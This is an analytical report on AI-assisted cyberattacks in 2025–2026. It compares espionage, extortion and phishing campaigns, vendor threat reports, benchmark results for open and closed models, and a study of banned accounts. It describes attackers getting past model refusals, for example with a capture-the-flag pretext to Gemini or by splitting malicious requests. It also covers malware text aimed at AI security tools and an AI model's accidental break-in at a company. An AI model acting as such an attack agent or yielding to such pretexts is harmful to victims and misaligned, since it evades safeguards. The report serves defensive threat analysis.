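Errors can also reveal to investigators that an attacker is using AI. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity reported on UTA0388, a China-aligned hacking group that emailed links to malicious software. Some of the emails combined English, Mandarin and German, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*. The malicious archives contained odd extra files, including pornographic videos and Buddhist chants. CyCraft's *Attacking Asia with AI* adds that the group collected outdated email addresses and some that could not receive mail.

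Volexity argued that a person who understood the campaign's purpose would not have made such choices, but acknowledged that no single oddity proved the use of a language model. It concluded with medium confidence that the group used automation, "LLM or otherwise", with little or no human oversight in some cases (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) confirms part of this. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with the group's. Phishing messages had reportedly come from an email address tied to at least one of the accounts. The account holders used ChatGPT to write emails in several languages and to help with malware.

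OpenAI's evidence does not show that the emails went out unsupervised. The users often asked for changes in tone or added details about particular institutions, although they left implausible contact details in the signatures. They also looked into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, another AI model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead. The implausible details are therefore good evidence that the group used AI, but weaker evidence that nobody was checking the output.

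UTA0388 also had less reason to check for errors than the spies who used Claude. An email in the wrong language usually loses the sender one potential victim, and the group sent up to 26 emails in three days. Volexity did not have enough data to say whether the approach worked, but expected the volume to create many opportunities. For a group already inside a network, one careless login could end the operation. Looking for nonsensical errors will therefore mostly expose attackers who risk little by being careless.

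### Which errors software can catch

Anthropic concluded that hallucination "remains an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". The size of that obstacle depends partly on whether ordinary software can check the agent's findings instead of a person.

| Agent's claim | Possible automatic check | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit works | Wait for the target's system to connect back | The system may be a decoy |
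| A password works | Log in and request something only that user can see | The login may alert the victim |
| A file contains certain data | Search the agent's logs for the data | The agent may have misunderstood it |
| A document is secret | Search for it on the web | The same facts may be public in another form |
| There is no way in | No simple check | The agent may have missed something |

The spies' framework already used the first check. The second would have caught ARTEMIS's login error, and it requires only a simple program that checks the page's content instead of relying on the code "200 OK". Fabricated credentials should therefore be among the easier faults to fix. Judging whether information is valuable to an intelligence service is much harder to automate.

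Attackers could also have a second language model review the first one's claims. In an analysis of how to score attacks on AI models, Noumi and colleagues show why this may help less than expected. Suppose half of an agent's claims are true, and a reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. Then 90 per cent of the accepted claims are true. Requiring a second, equally accurate reviewer to accept them too would raise this to almost 99 per cent if the reviewers' errors were independent, but it would stay at 90 per cent if both made the same mistakes. Two copies of one model are likely to share some mistakes, so trying a claimed password is usually a better check than asking another copy about it.

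Defenders can also undermine any check that relies on the target's responses by falsifying those responses. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had five recent models attack a deliberately insecure online shop through Claude Code. The researchers altered some of the shop's responses in half of the runs. In one task, they made successful attacks on the database look like failures. The models proved and correctly reported the database flaw in 44 per cent of normal runs, but in none of the 75 altered runs. In those 75, they typically made 14 more attempts than in the matching normal run, and never found the remaining way to prove the flaw.

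This is the opposite of Claude's error, because the flaw was real and the agents failed to confirm it. The agents generally did not claim to have found what they could not prove. When Chen and colleagues repeated the task 18 times with altered responses and twice as much time, none of the reports definitely listed the flaw as found, though four were unclear. The instructions had required the agents to verify their findings, so they might be less careful without that requirement.

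### Whether errors still prevent fully autonomous attacks

Peng and colleagues still saw false flags after they switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which suggests that false claims are not limited to weak models. Opus 4.6 did avoid other errors. Only 5 of 30 runs with DeepSeek-V3.2 completed the puzzle that required combining two flaws, whereas three simple frameworks all completed it reliably with Opus 4.6. These studies used different tasks and definitions from the 2025 tests, so they do not show how much the rate of false claims has fallen.

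But an agent does not have to be free of errors to finish an attack. It only has to recover from enough of them. On the British government's 32-step simulated attack, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and Claude Opus 5 later succeeded in 8 of 10. If all the steps were equally difficult, that would correspond to a rise in reliability per step from about 96 to 99 per cent, including any mistakes the model corrected itself:

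$$0.3^{1/32} \approx 0.963 \qquad 0.8^{1/32} \approx 0.993$$

No person checked the models' claims along the way, but many were tested when the models used them on the network. If a password was false, it didn't work, and the model could try something else.

Anthropic's claim was therefore reasonable for the models the spies used, but by mid-2026 such errors no longer stopped a model from completing a long attack on a small, weakly defended network. The errors probably matter more where a failed login has consequences, or where the attacker needs to know which of many documents are worth reading.

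An agent's mistakes do not necessarily protect the victim, as Claude Opus 4.7's accidental break-in at a real company and the missing keys in the JADEPUFFER extortion operation showed.

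## Whether open-weight models or conventional tools could have done it

How much Claude helped the attackers depends on what they would have used instead. They could have worked without a language model, as hackers had for decades, or downloaded an open-weight model and run it where no developer could monitor its use. Without any model, the spies would probably have needed a larger team, and the extortionist would have had fewer victims or made cruder threats. The open-weight models of mid-2025 could have done part of the work, but less reliably than Claude. By mid-2026, the best open-weight models had overtaken the Claude models that the attackers used.

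### The campaigns without a language model

After the November disclosure, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", CyberScoop reported. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for going public but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which could have been done with standard tools. DeepLearning.AI's *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* says other researchers similarly found that agents do not automate attacks much better than decades-old hacking tools.

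For most individual steps, the critics are right that conventional tools exist.

| Stage | What conventional tools automate | What they leave to a person or a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scanning thousands of addresses and matching software to known flaws | Judging which of hundreds of services is worth attacking |
| Entry | Running stored exploits and trying common passwords | Adapting an exploit to the target and working out why it failed |
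| Credential theft | Extracting and cracking passwords from standard systems | Spotting login details in unfamiliar software |
| Lateral movement | Trying one stolen password on many machines | Deciding which systems matter |
| Data theft | Copying files and searching for fixed patterns, such as card numbers | Reading documents and ranking them by value |
| Extortion | Filling in a standard ransom note | Setting a price from the victim's accounts and tailoring the threat |

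Conventional programs can choose the next step in an attack if their programmers foresaw the situation. BloodHound, for example, finds routes to administrator accounts in Windows networks, and Incalmo's route finder was also conventional code. Such programs work badly in situations their programmers didn't foresee. Caldera, the automated attack tool in the Carnegie Mellon study, kept attacking the machine it was running on, and Incalmo got stuck at reconnaissance on a real university network.

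Many attackers can get in without anything in the right-hand column. Daniel Card, a security professional quoted by The Stack, complained that criminals still wreck organisations "with bash scripts", which are simple files of commands. Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic attackers don't need to look for new flaws while years-old ones still work.

An alarm that detects a suspicious scan works whether a person or Claude started the scan. But Beaumont's point about detection is harder to apply in practice, because professional testers use the same programs as attackers. Finding those programs on a network therefore does not prove a break-in.

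Jacob Klein of Anthropic based his case on labour. He told CyberScoop that the operator could "scale themselves fairly dramatically" and that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. Suppose he was right, and that a person without Claude would have succeeded at the same rate, about four targets in 30. In the same time, one person could have attacked three targets instead of 30. The expected number of break-ins falls from 4 to 0.4, and the chance of at least one is

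$$1-\left(\frac{26}{30}\right)^3 \approx 0.35$$

This probably exaggerates the benefit. Claude invented some of its findings, so a skilled hacker might have succeeded more often, and would not have had to build the framework first. A government with ten hackers to spare could also have run the whole campaign without AI. Claude mostly reduced the number of people the spies needed, and there is no sign that it gave them an ability they lacked.

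A lone criminal cannot easily recruit nine accomplices, because they would want a share of the money and might talk to the police. Working alone with conventional tools, the extortionist could still have scanned for VPN gateways, logged in with stolen passwords and sent every victim the same note, but would have had much less time to read each victim's accounts and write a separate profit plan.

### The FortiGate break-ins

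A case from early 2026 shows in detail what AI adds to conventional tools, because the attacker left plans, scripts and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. The Amazon Web Services report *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking criminal or small group that got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. These devices are firewalls that also let staff log in remotely. Some victims owned several, so the attacker breached fewer than 600 organisations.

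The method of entry did not require AI. The attacker scanned the internet for FortiGate login pages and tried common passwords on accounts without multi-factor authentication. Each device's settings file then provided more passwords and a map of the network behind it. Inside the network, a custom program ran an ordinary port scanner and vulnerability scanner and produced a ranked list of targets. The attacker used well-known open-source tools to steal passwords, and in confirmed cases took a Windows network's complete password database.

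AI wrote many of the programs that connected these steps. It also wrote attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. In one instance, the attacker sent a model the full layout of an active victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked how to get into the remaining systems. AWS says that so much custom software would normally indicate a well-resourced development team.

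The plans worked only on networks that matched them. If the victim had patched a flaw or closed a port, the attacker could not debug the failed attempt and moved on to an easier target. Claude Code can read an error message and try something else by itself, which would have helped here. But this attacker still reached hundreds of devices, so crime on this scale does not require an agent that adapts. Such an agent would be more useful to an intelligence service that wants documents from a particular ministry, because the service cannot switch to an easier target.

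AWS found that the attacker used at least two commercial AI providers but did not name them. A summary reposted elsewhere under the title *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* names DeepSeek and Claude, but AWS's report neither supports nor contradicts this.

### Downloadable models in the summer of 2025

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get open-weight models "regulated out of existence", according to The Stack. The spies had used Claude, a closed model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, has published scores that help in judging whether an open-weight model could have replaced it.

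The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in CAISI's tests. CVE-Bench requires the model to exploit known flaws in real web applications, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real programming problems.

| Model | Weights | Cybench | CVE-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 46.9 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 73.5 | 65.6 | 63.0 |
| gpt-oss | Open | 49.5 | 42.2 | 42.6 |
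| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 40.0 | 36.7 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 35.5 | 36.0 | 44.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 40.0 | 50.5 | 56.2 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is free to download, solved about one more Cybench puzzle than Claude Opus 4, so on that test alone it would have looked as good. On CVE-Bench, which is closer to what the spies did, gpt-oss solved less than two-thirds as many tasks as Opus 4, and DeepSeek V3.1 solved just over half as many.

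The extortionist had even fewer models to choose from, because OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August and DeepSeek released V3.1 later that month, after Anthropic had identified the extortion campaign. Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November, too late for either attacker. The spies could have used the original Kimi K2, released in July, or Alibaba's Qwen models, which are not in CAISI's table. The original Kimi K2 was probably no better than Kimi K2 Thinking, which trailed Opus 4 on all three tests.

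Open models had one clear advantage for criminals, which was that they complied with more malicious requests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI has a political interest in such comparisons, and the US commerce secretary introduced this one by announcing that "American AI dominates". But the British AISI also found that open models were behind.

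Attackers could have trained an open model further to make it better at hacking. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss before releasing it, using capture-the-flag puzzles in an agentic coding environment. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025. Wei and colleagues had greatly improved a small Qwen model in a similar way, but on puzzles for high school students.

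AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged the best closed models by 6 to 10 months. By that estimate, an open model from August 2025 would have been roughly as good at hacking as the best closed models of October 2024 to February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out at the end of that period.

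Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon had shown with Incalmo that models of that generation could do a great deal when supported by good software. An open-weight model could probably also have handled much of the work after a theft, since the gpt-oss models in *Ransomware 3.0* found most of the sensitive files and wrote ransom notes.

Attackers did not have to build all the supporting software themselves. The Stack notes that tools for automating hacking through MCP are easy to find. HexStrike AI, an open-source program that was public by August 2025, connects a language model to more than 150 security tools. Villager, a Chinese tool from the same summer, combines the hacking programs in Kali Linux with DeepSeek models. Such tools let a model operate a scanner, but they do not make it better at deciding what to do with the results, which is where Claude's advantage on real software would have mattered.

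The evidence suggests that the spies could have run a similar campaign with an open model, but with fewer successes or more human correction. If AISI's estimate of the lag is right, an open model as good as Opus 4 would have appeared between November 2025 and March 2026, so waiting for one would have delayed the campaign by only two to six months.

### The gap in 2026

The lag has since shrunk, by AISI's measure. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's shorter hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI is less certain of the second comparison because it uses fewer tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus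 4.6, from February, which puts it well ahead of the models available to the attackers in 2025.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits for the Chrome browser. It failed to run its own code through any of the 41 flaws tested, while the leading American models succeeded with 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, as a White House adviser alleged, the training data would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. This is speculation. The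 gap matters little for repeating the 2025 campaigns, because the attackers relied on known methods.

Open models have become more persistent too. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.2 often completed reconnaissance or an early stage of a break-in but solved none of the challenges in one of its test suites. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches much better. In October, Irregular reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

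The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this does not mean the gap has widened again. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers GLM-5.3 about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability.

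A half-year lag can still make a large difference. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both closed OpenAI models had broken into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately built in a way through.

Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Thirty runs would cost about $2,550 with Claude and $36 with DeepSeek. The saving could matter to a petty criminal attacking thousands of small businesses, but would hardly matter to an intelligence service.

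### Attackers who used open or mixed models

A Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai, known as "knaithe", used DeepSeek as the main model for an attack campaign in 2026. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the hacker ran DeepSeek through Hermes, an open-source agent framework, and gave it instructions over the messaging app Telegram. The agent then searched for targets, collected exploit tools and started attacks without further help.

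*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) lists three autonomous attempts, all of which failed. The hacker's manual attacks did better, and one of them resulted in stolen data. The DeepSeek agent failed because the targets required a login or had switched off a vulnerable setting, so Claude might have failed against them too.

Other attackers have combined models. In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong with records of a Chinese espionage campaign against government bodies and financial firms. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers used both Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro to rework exploits, find ways around defences and create phishing pages. They stole employee data from a government system in Thailand and login details from one in Afghanistan.

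The closest case to the 2025 espionage campaign took place in Taiwan in July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* (2026), attackers used the open-source frameworks Hermes and OpenClaw to run up to eight agents at once for four days. The agents mapped 21 government systems, got into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli company Dream, which found the attackers' files, could not determine which model they had used, so the attack shows that public frameworks are good enough for such a campaign but not whether open-weight models are.

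The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) adds that the hackers like DeepSeek because it performs well and they can customise it, although TeamT5 could not always identify the model. The groups may also have increased their attacks for other reasons.

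Together, these cases make it very likely that a group could run much of an espionage campaign on open models in 2026, but none shows that an open model could have replaced Claude in September 2025.

### Why a Chinese group would use Claude

The security researcher known as The Grugq asked why Chinese hackers "have to use Anthropic" if China is doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade of Cisco also found the choice odd.

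Better performance partly explains why the spies used Claude rather than an open model. On CVE-Bench, Opus 4 scored far higher than any open model they could have downloaded, including China's best public models. A secret Chinese model might have been stronger, but nobody has produced evidence of one. Performance does not explain why the spies preferred Claude to GPT-5, which had been available since August and did just as well on CVE-Bench and much better on Cybench.

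Claude Code was also convenient because it was a finished agent that could already use a terminal and connect to other tools. A group using DeepSeek would have had to find or build an agent, then rent powerful computers or use somebody else's service to run the model. This explanation fits what the hacker knaithe did in 2026. Once good open-source frameworks were available, knaithe settled on DeepSeek and only briefly tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

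The hackers may have been contractors. Documents leaked in 2024 from the Chinese company i-Soon showed that private firms break into foreign networks for Chinese government agencies. A small contractor may not have access to a government's own models and could have bought the best product available. The hackers' office hours and apparent handover of access to other teams would fit a company that sells break-ins to a client, but a government unit could also keep office hours and pass its work to colleagues. Anthropic has not said that contractors were involved.

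Saade's theory that the hackers wanted to be seen has the least support of the four. It conflicts with their efforts to hide, and it would mean they relied on Anthropic to catch them, identify them as Chinese and announce it.

The spies may also have judged that getting caught would do them little harm. Anthropic could close their accounts but not arrest them, and they had already broken into several organisations before it closed the accounts. They did lose some secrecy, because Anthropic saw whom they were attacking and warned the victims. That would be a good reason to switch to a model on their own machines, but the attackers Hunt.io found were still using Claude Code in 2026, after Anthropic had publicised the espionage campaign.

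## What different companies reported about AI in attacks

Other companies reported on attackers' use of AI in 2025, and most of the uses they described were milder than the two Claude campaigns. OpenAI described people using ChatGPT to fix malware and polish phishing emails, and concluded that its models had given them no new abilities. Google found malware that sent requests to a language model while running. Yet Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for victims, did not think AI had directly caused the year's breaches. The companies examined different products and parts of an attack, and they used "new" to mean different things.

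### OpenAI's cases

Two of the ten cases in the June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) involve hacking. In one, a Russian-speaking developer wrote Windows malware and hid it in a copy of a popular program that displays crosshairs for video games. The developer opened a new ChatGPT account for each small improvement and abandoned it after one conversation. When the malware crashed, the developer pasted the code and the error message into ChatGPT. OpenAI did not consider the malware particularly novel and saw no sign that it had spread widely.

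The other case involved accounts that OpenAI linked to APT5 and APT15, two hacking groups publicly attributed to China. Some of the users wanted scripts for guessing passwords or scanning for open ports. One was researching how to automate penetration testing by giving a model the results of a scan, running the commands it wrote, and returning the output so it could write more. Claude Code works in the same kind of loop. OpenAI published this about three months before the espionage campaign began, and reported no evidence that the user had tried the method on a target.

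OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described three more hacking cases. In one, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking developer's openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for components with innocent uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. In another, Korean-speaking users drafted phishing emails and worked on code for stealing browser passwords. Their activity overlapped with attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had written the malware in those attacks.

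UTA0388, the phishing group whose emails mixed several languages, is the best-documented case because outside investigators had also seen its emails and malware. OpenAI rated its operators as technically competent but unsophisticated. For example, they discussed in detail how to encrypt their malware's traffic, then used a simple fixed key. OpenAI thought the group mainly gained more fluent emails, faster coding and quicker adjustments when something failed.

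### Google's malware

In January 2025, Google found that attackers were using its Gemini models to be more productive rather than to do new things. But on 5 November, eight days before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described a "new operational phase of AI abuse" and listed five malicious programs with AI features.

The strongest case was PROMPTSTEAL, malware that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL posed as an image generator. While the victim used it, it requested Windows commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the small open-weight model that Wei and colleagues had improved in their experiments. It ran the commands without checking them, collecting information about the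 computer and copying documents into one folder, then sent the results to the attackers.

PROMPTSTEAL's design was new, but it did not give attackers a new ability. Malware authors can write such commands into a program themselves, and the result would probably be more reliable. Having a model generate them during the attack may help the malware evade antivirus software that looks for known code. Unlike the spies who used Claude, PROMPTSTEAL did not use its model as an agent.

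Google had seen two of the other four programs, QUIETVAULT and FRUITSHELL, in real operations. QUIETVAULT steals developers' login tokens, and it also used AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for more secrets. FRUITSHELL contained text meant to get past AI-based security software. PROMPTFLUX, one version of which was supposed to have Gemini rewrite its code every hour, was unfinished and could not compromise a network. The fourth program, PromptLock, was the prototype from New York University.

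Some of the attackers who used Gemini directly had more in common with the extortionist and the spies. A suspected Chinese attacker used it for help with reconnaissance, phishing, lateral movement and data theft, including on unfamiliar cloud systems. Another asked it to find weaknesses in a compromised system, and Gemini refused. When the attacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, Gemini gave useful information, and the attacker began many later requests with the same claim.

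### The judgements side by side

| Report from 2025 | Strongest case | What the AI did | The company's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Chinese-linked groups | Answered questions and wrote scripts | No abilities beyond what public sources offer |
| Anthropic, August | The extortion campaign | Ran commands on victims' networks | Attackers have adapted to exploit AI's most advanced capabilities |
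| OpenAI, October | UTA0388 | Wrote emails and code | No new tactics, only small gains in efficiency |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, November | PROMPTSTEAL | Wrote commands that malware then ran | A new phase, although some of the malware is experimental |
| Anthropic, November | The espionage campaign | Did most of the hands-on work | Known methods at unusual speed and scale |

### Why the accounts differ

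Part of the difference comes from the products. Someone who uses ChatGPT as a chat service has to copy each answer to another machine and try it there. OpenAI says the Russian-speaking developer did not use its models to run any tools, and that it cannot verify what people do outside its platform. Claude Code runs commands itself, so it attracts people who want that done for them, and Anthropic sees much more of the attack.

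One of Anthropic's findings seems to contradict this. Guru and colleagues found that banned accounts had statistically indistinguishable risk scores whether they used only chat, only coding tools or only the API, which lets other software use a model. However, the score also reflects the attacker's aims and the possible harm, so equal scores do not mean that people used the products in the same way. A person who got help with ransomware through chat could score as highly as one whose agent explored a network.

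Companies also can see different parts of an attack. Mandiant spent more than 500,000 hours investigating incidents in 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". Most successful intrusions still resulted from human and organisational failures. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 32 per cent of cases and by deceiving people over the phone in 11 per cent.

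Mandiant and Google Threat Intelligence Group belong to the same company, so rival business interests cannot explain the contrast between "a new phase" and "not the year". Both descriptions would fit if a few attackers were trying new methods while most victims were breached with old ones. Mandiant's experience is also poor evidence that attackers rarely used AI. At Harbour Dental Supplies, an investigator would find a login with the technician's password, but the record would look the same whether a person or Claude had logged in. Even if Claude had, the stolen password would still be a direct cause of the breach.

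In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team published a report on CaptiveCrunch, its name for a method of stealing data and delivering malware. According to Anthropic, the attackers had compromised companies that run hotel WiFi and redirected guests' traffic to their own servers, where they tried to trick the guests into installing malware. Anthropic tracks the group as GTG-20006 and links it to Russian espionage. Anthropic could see from the group's use of Claude that AI agents checked whether security products detected the malware and rebuilt it until they no longer did, which a hotel's servers or a guest's phone would hardly reveal.

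The largest disagreement is about what counts as new, and it means OpenAI and Anthropic can agree on the facts of a case but describe it very differently. OpenAI considers whether its models gave attackers an ability they could not have got elsewhere. The espionage campaign would also fail that test, since Logan Graham testified that it involved no fundamentally novel methods. Anthropic looks for "uplift", or how much faster, more widely or more deeply attackers can work with AI than without it. By this standard, the spies gained a lot, while UTA0388 gained a little.

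Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that none of its latest cases depended on an entirely novel technique. In one of them, a hacktivist it calls GTG-50029 used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and created administrator accounts on at least four victims' sites. Although this flaw was new, exploiting flaws to break into websites was already an established technique.

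Each company also has a commercial interest in what it reports. OpenAI benefits from reassuring people, and its October report stresses that its models refused malicious requests and that people used ChatGPT to spot scams up to three times as often as to run them. Google sells security services, and Kutscher's post recommends some of them. Anthropic's warnings about Claude make it look dangerous but also very capable.

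The companies' commercial interests probably influence the headlines more than the evidence. Google disclosed that PROMPTFLUX relied on its own model, Gemini, and both Claude campaigns became public because Anthropic reported them. If commercial interests determined the findings, companies would mostly expose their rivals' products. OpenAI and Anthropic also agree that attackers were mostly using known methods, although Anthropic could have made its cases sound more dramatic by denying it.

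### The study of 832 banned accounts

The study by Guru and colleagues is the best attempt to find out how typical the two campaigns were, which a few striking cases cannot show. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised what each account had done and matched the activity to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
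|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising malicious files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from compromised machines | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The study contains 13,873 observations, or 16.7 per account. The median account used 16 different techniques, so an observation seems to mean roughly that an account used a technique at least once. An attacker who scanned one network may therefore count the same as one who scanned a thousand. The percentages show what share of attackers used Claude for a task, not how much of the task Claude did.

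Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up three components:

$$R = P + M + I$$

Here $P$ stands for the attacker's profile, $M$ for the model's contribution to the harm the attacker wanted, and $I$ for the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any one of them is zero. Guru and colleagues used addition so that incomplete cases would still register. Suppose an attacker has Claude write working ransomware but Anthropic knows of no victim. With 25 points for the profile, 25 for the model's contribution and none for impact, the attacker would score 50 under addition and zero under multiplication. The score measures how worrying a case is, not how likely the attack is to succeed.

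The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Attackers also used Claude more for work inside a network. Looking up the accounts on a compromised system became 8.9 per cent more common, while phishing fell by 8.6 per cent.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Using their more precise figures of 33.5 and 56.1 per cent, the ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts grew by a factor of

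$$\frac{0.561/0.439}{0.335/0.665} \approx 2.5$$

If attackers had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become 2.5 times better at catching and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the low-risk ones, to get this result. That improvement would be large but conceivable. Anthropic had still relied on ad hoc searches to find the extortion campaign. Changes among attackers and better detection probably both contributed.

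The score also has weaknesses. Anthropic is rating misuse of its own product, and it calculates the score partly from its own automated safety classifiers. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker, and the 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But they also list lateral movement among the activities that carry the highest risk weight, so the scoring method may account for some of the difference.

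The espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100 with only 30 techniques, nearly twice the median but fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Across the study, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so one accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in the other ($0.27^2 \approx 0.07$). The number of techniques also differed little by skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives averages of about 16 for the least skilled attackers and 20 for the most skilled. Because anyone can ask Claude about many techniques, using a lot of them is no longer a sign of expertise.

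### How typical the two campaigns were

The two campaigns were ordinary in some ways. Most of the banned accounts used Claude Code, as both attackers did, and most had Claude disguise malicious code, as the extortionist did. But only about one account in 15 used Claude to move through a victim's network, and some of those users may have asked for advice rather than letting Claude carry out the attack. Guru and colleagues call the espionage group the highest-risk attacker they had observed.

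*Announcing M-Trends 2026* (ilantz, 2026), a Google staff member's post about the company's research, similarly reports that attackers increasingly use AI, "especially during the early phases" of an attack.

The true share of attackers who use AI inside networks could be higher or lower than 6.5 per cent. The study leaves out accounts with little detail, such as those of people who asked one question about phishing, which would make serious attackers look more common than they are. But it also counts each account as one attacker, so attackers who spread their work over many accounts, as the spies did, may appear as several minor offenders. Attackers whom Anthropic never caught are not included.

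### Agent-run campaigns in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cyber operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, AI carried out the attack directly or coordinated the work. The attackers included spies, criminals and political activists.

GTG-20006, the group behind the hotel attacks, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its human operator stepped in mostly to refine the agents' instructions. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and had a lead agent divide work among many others. Some of its agents searched for unknown flaws in network equipment while their owners were away, and one such search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

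The hacktivist GTG-50029 got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets, or a third, compared with about 13 per cent for the spies in 2025. The hacktivist's targets included political parties, media and think tanks, which were probably easier to break into than large technology companies, so the higher rate does not show that the agents had improved. But the hacktivist, apparently one person, ran a campaign with more targets than the spies had.

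The criminal GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, and warns that they are not typical misuse. Most of them could therefore involve autonomous agents even if very few attackers used AI that way. Autonomy is also a poor measure of damage, because according to Anthropic a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

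Google's reports describe a slower change. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described attackers' use of AI in late 2025 as bringing productivity gains. The May edition contains stronger cases. In one, criminals planning a mass attack had a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. It bypassed the second login step in a widely used administration program, although the attacker still needed a valid password.

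Google is highly confident that the criminals used an AI model, though probably not Gemini, to find and exploit this flaw. The code had textbook formatting, long explanations and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have done that first.

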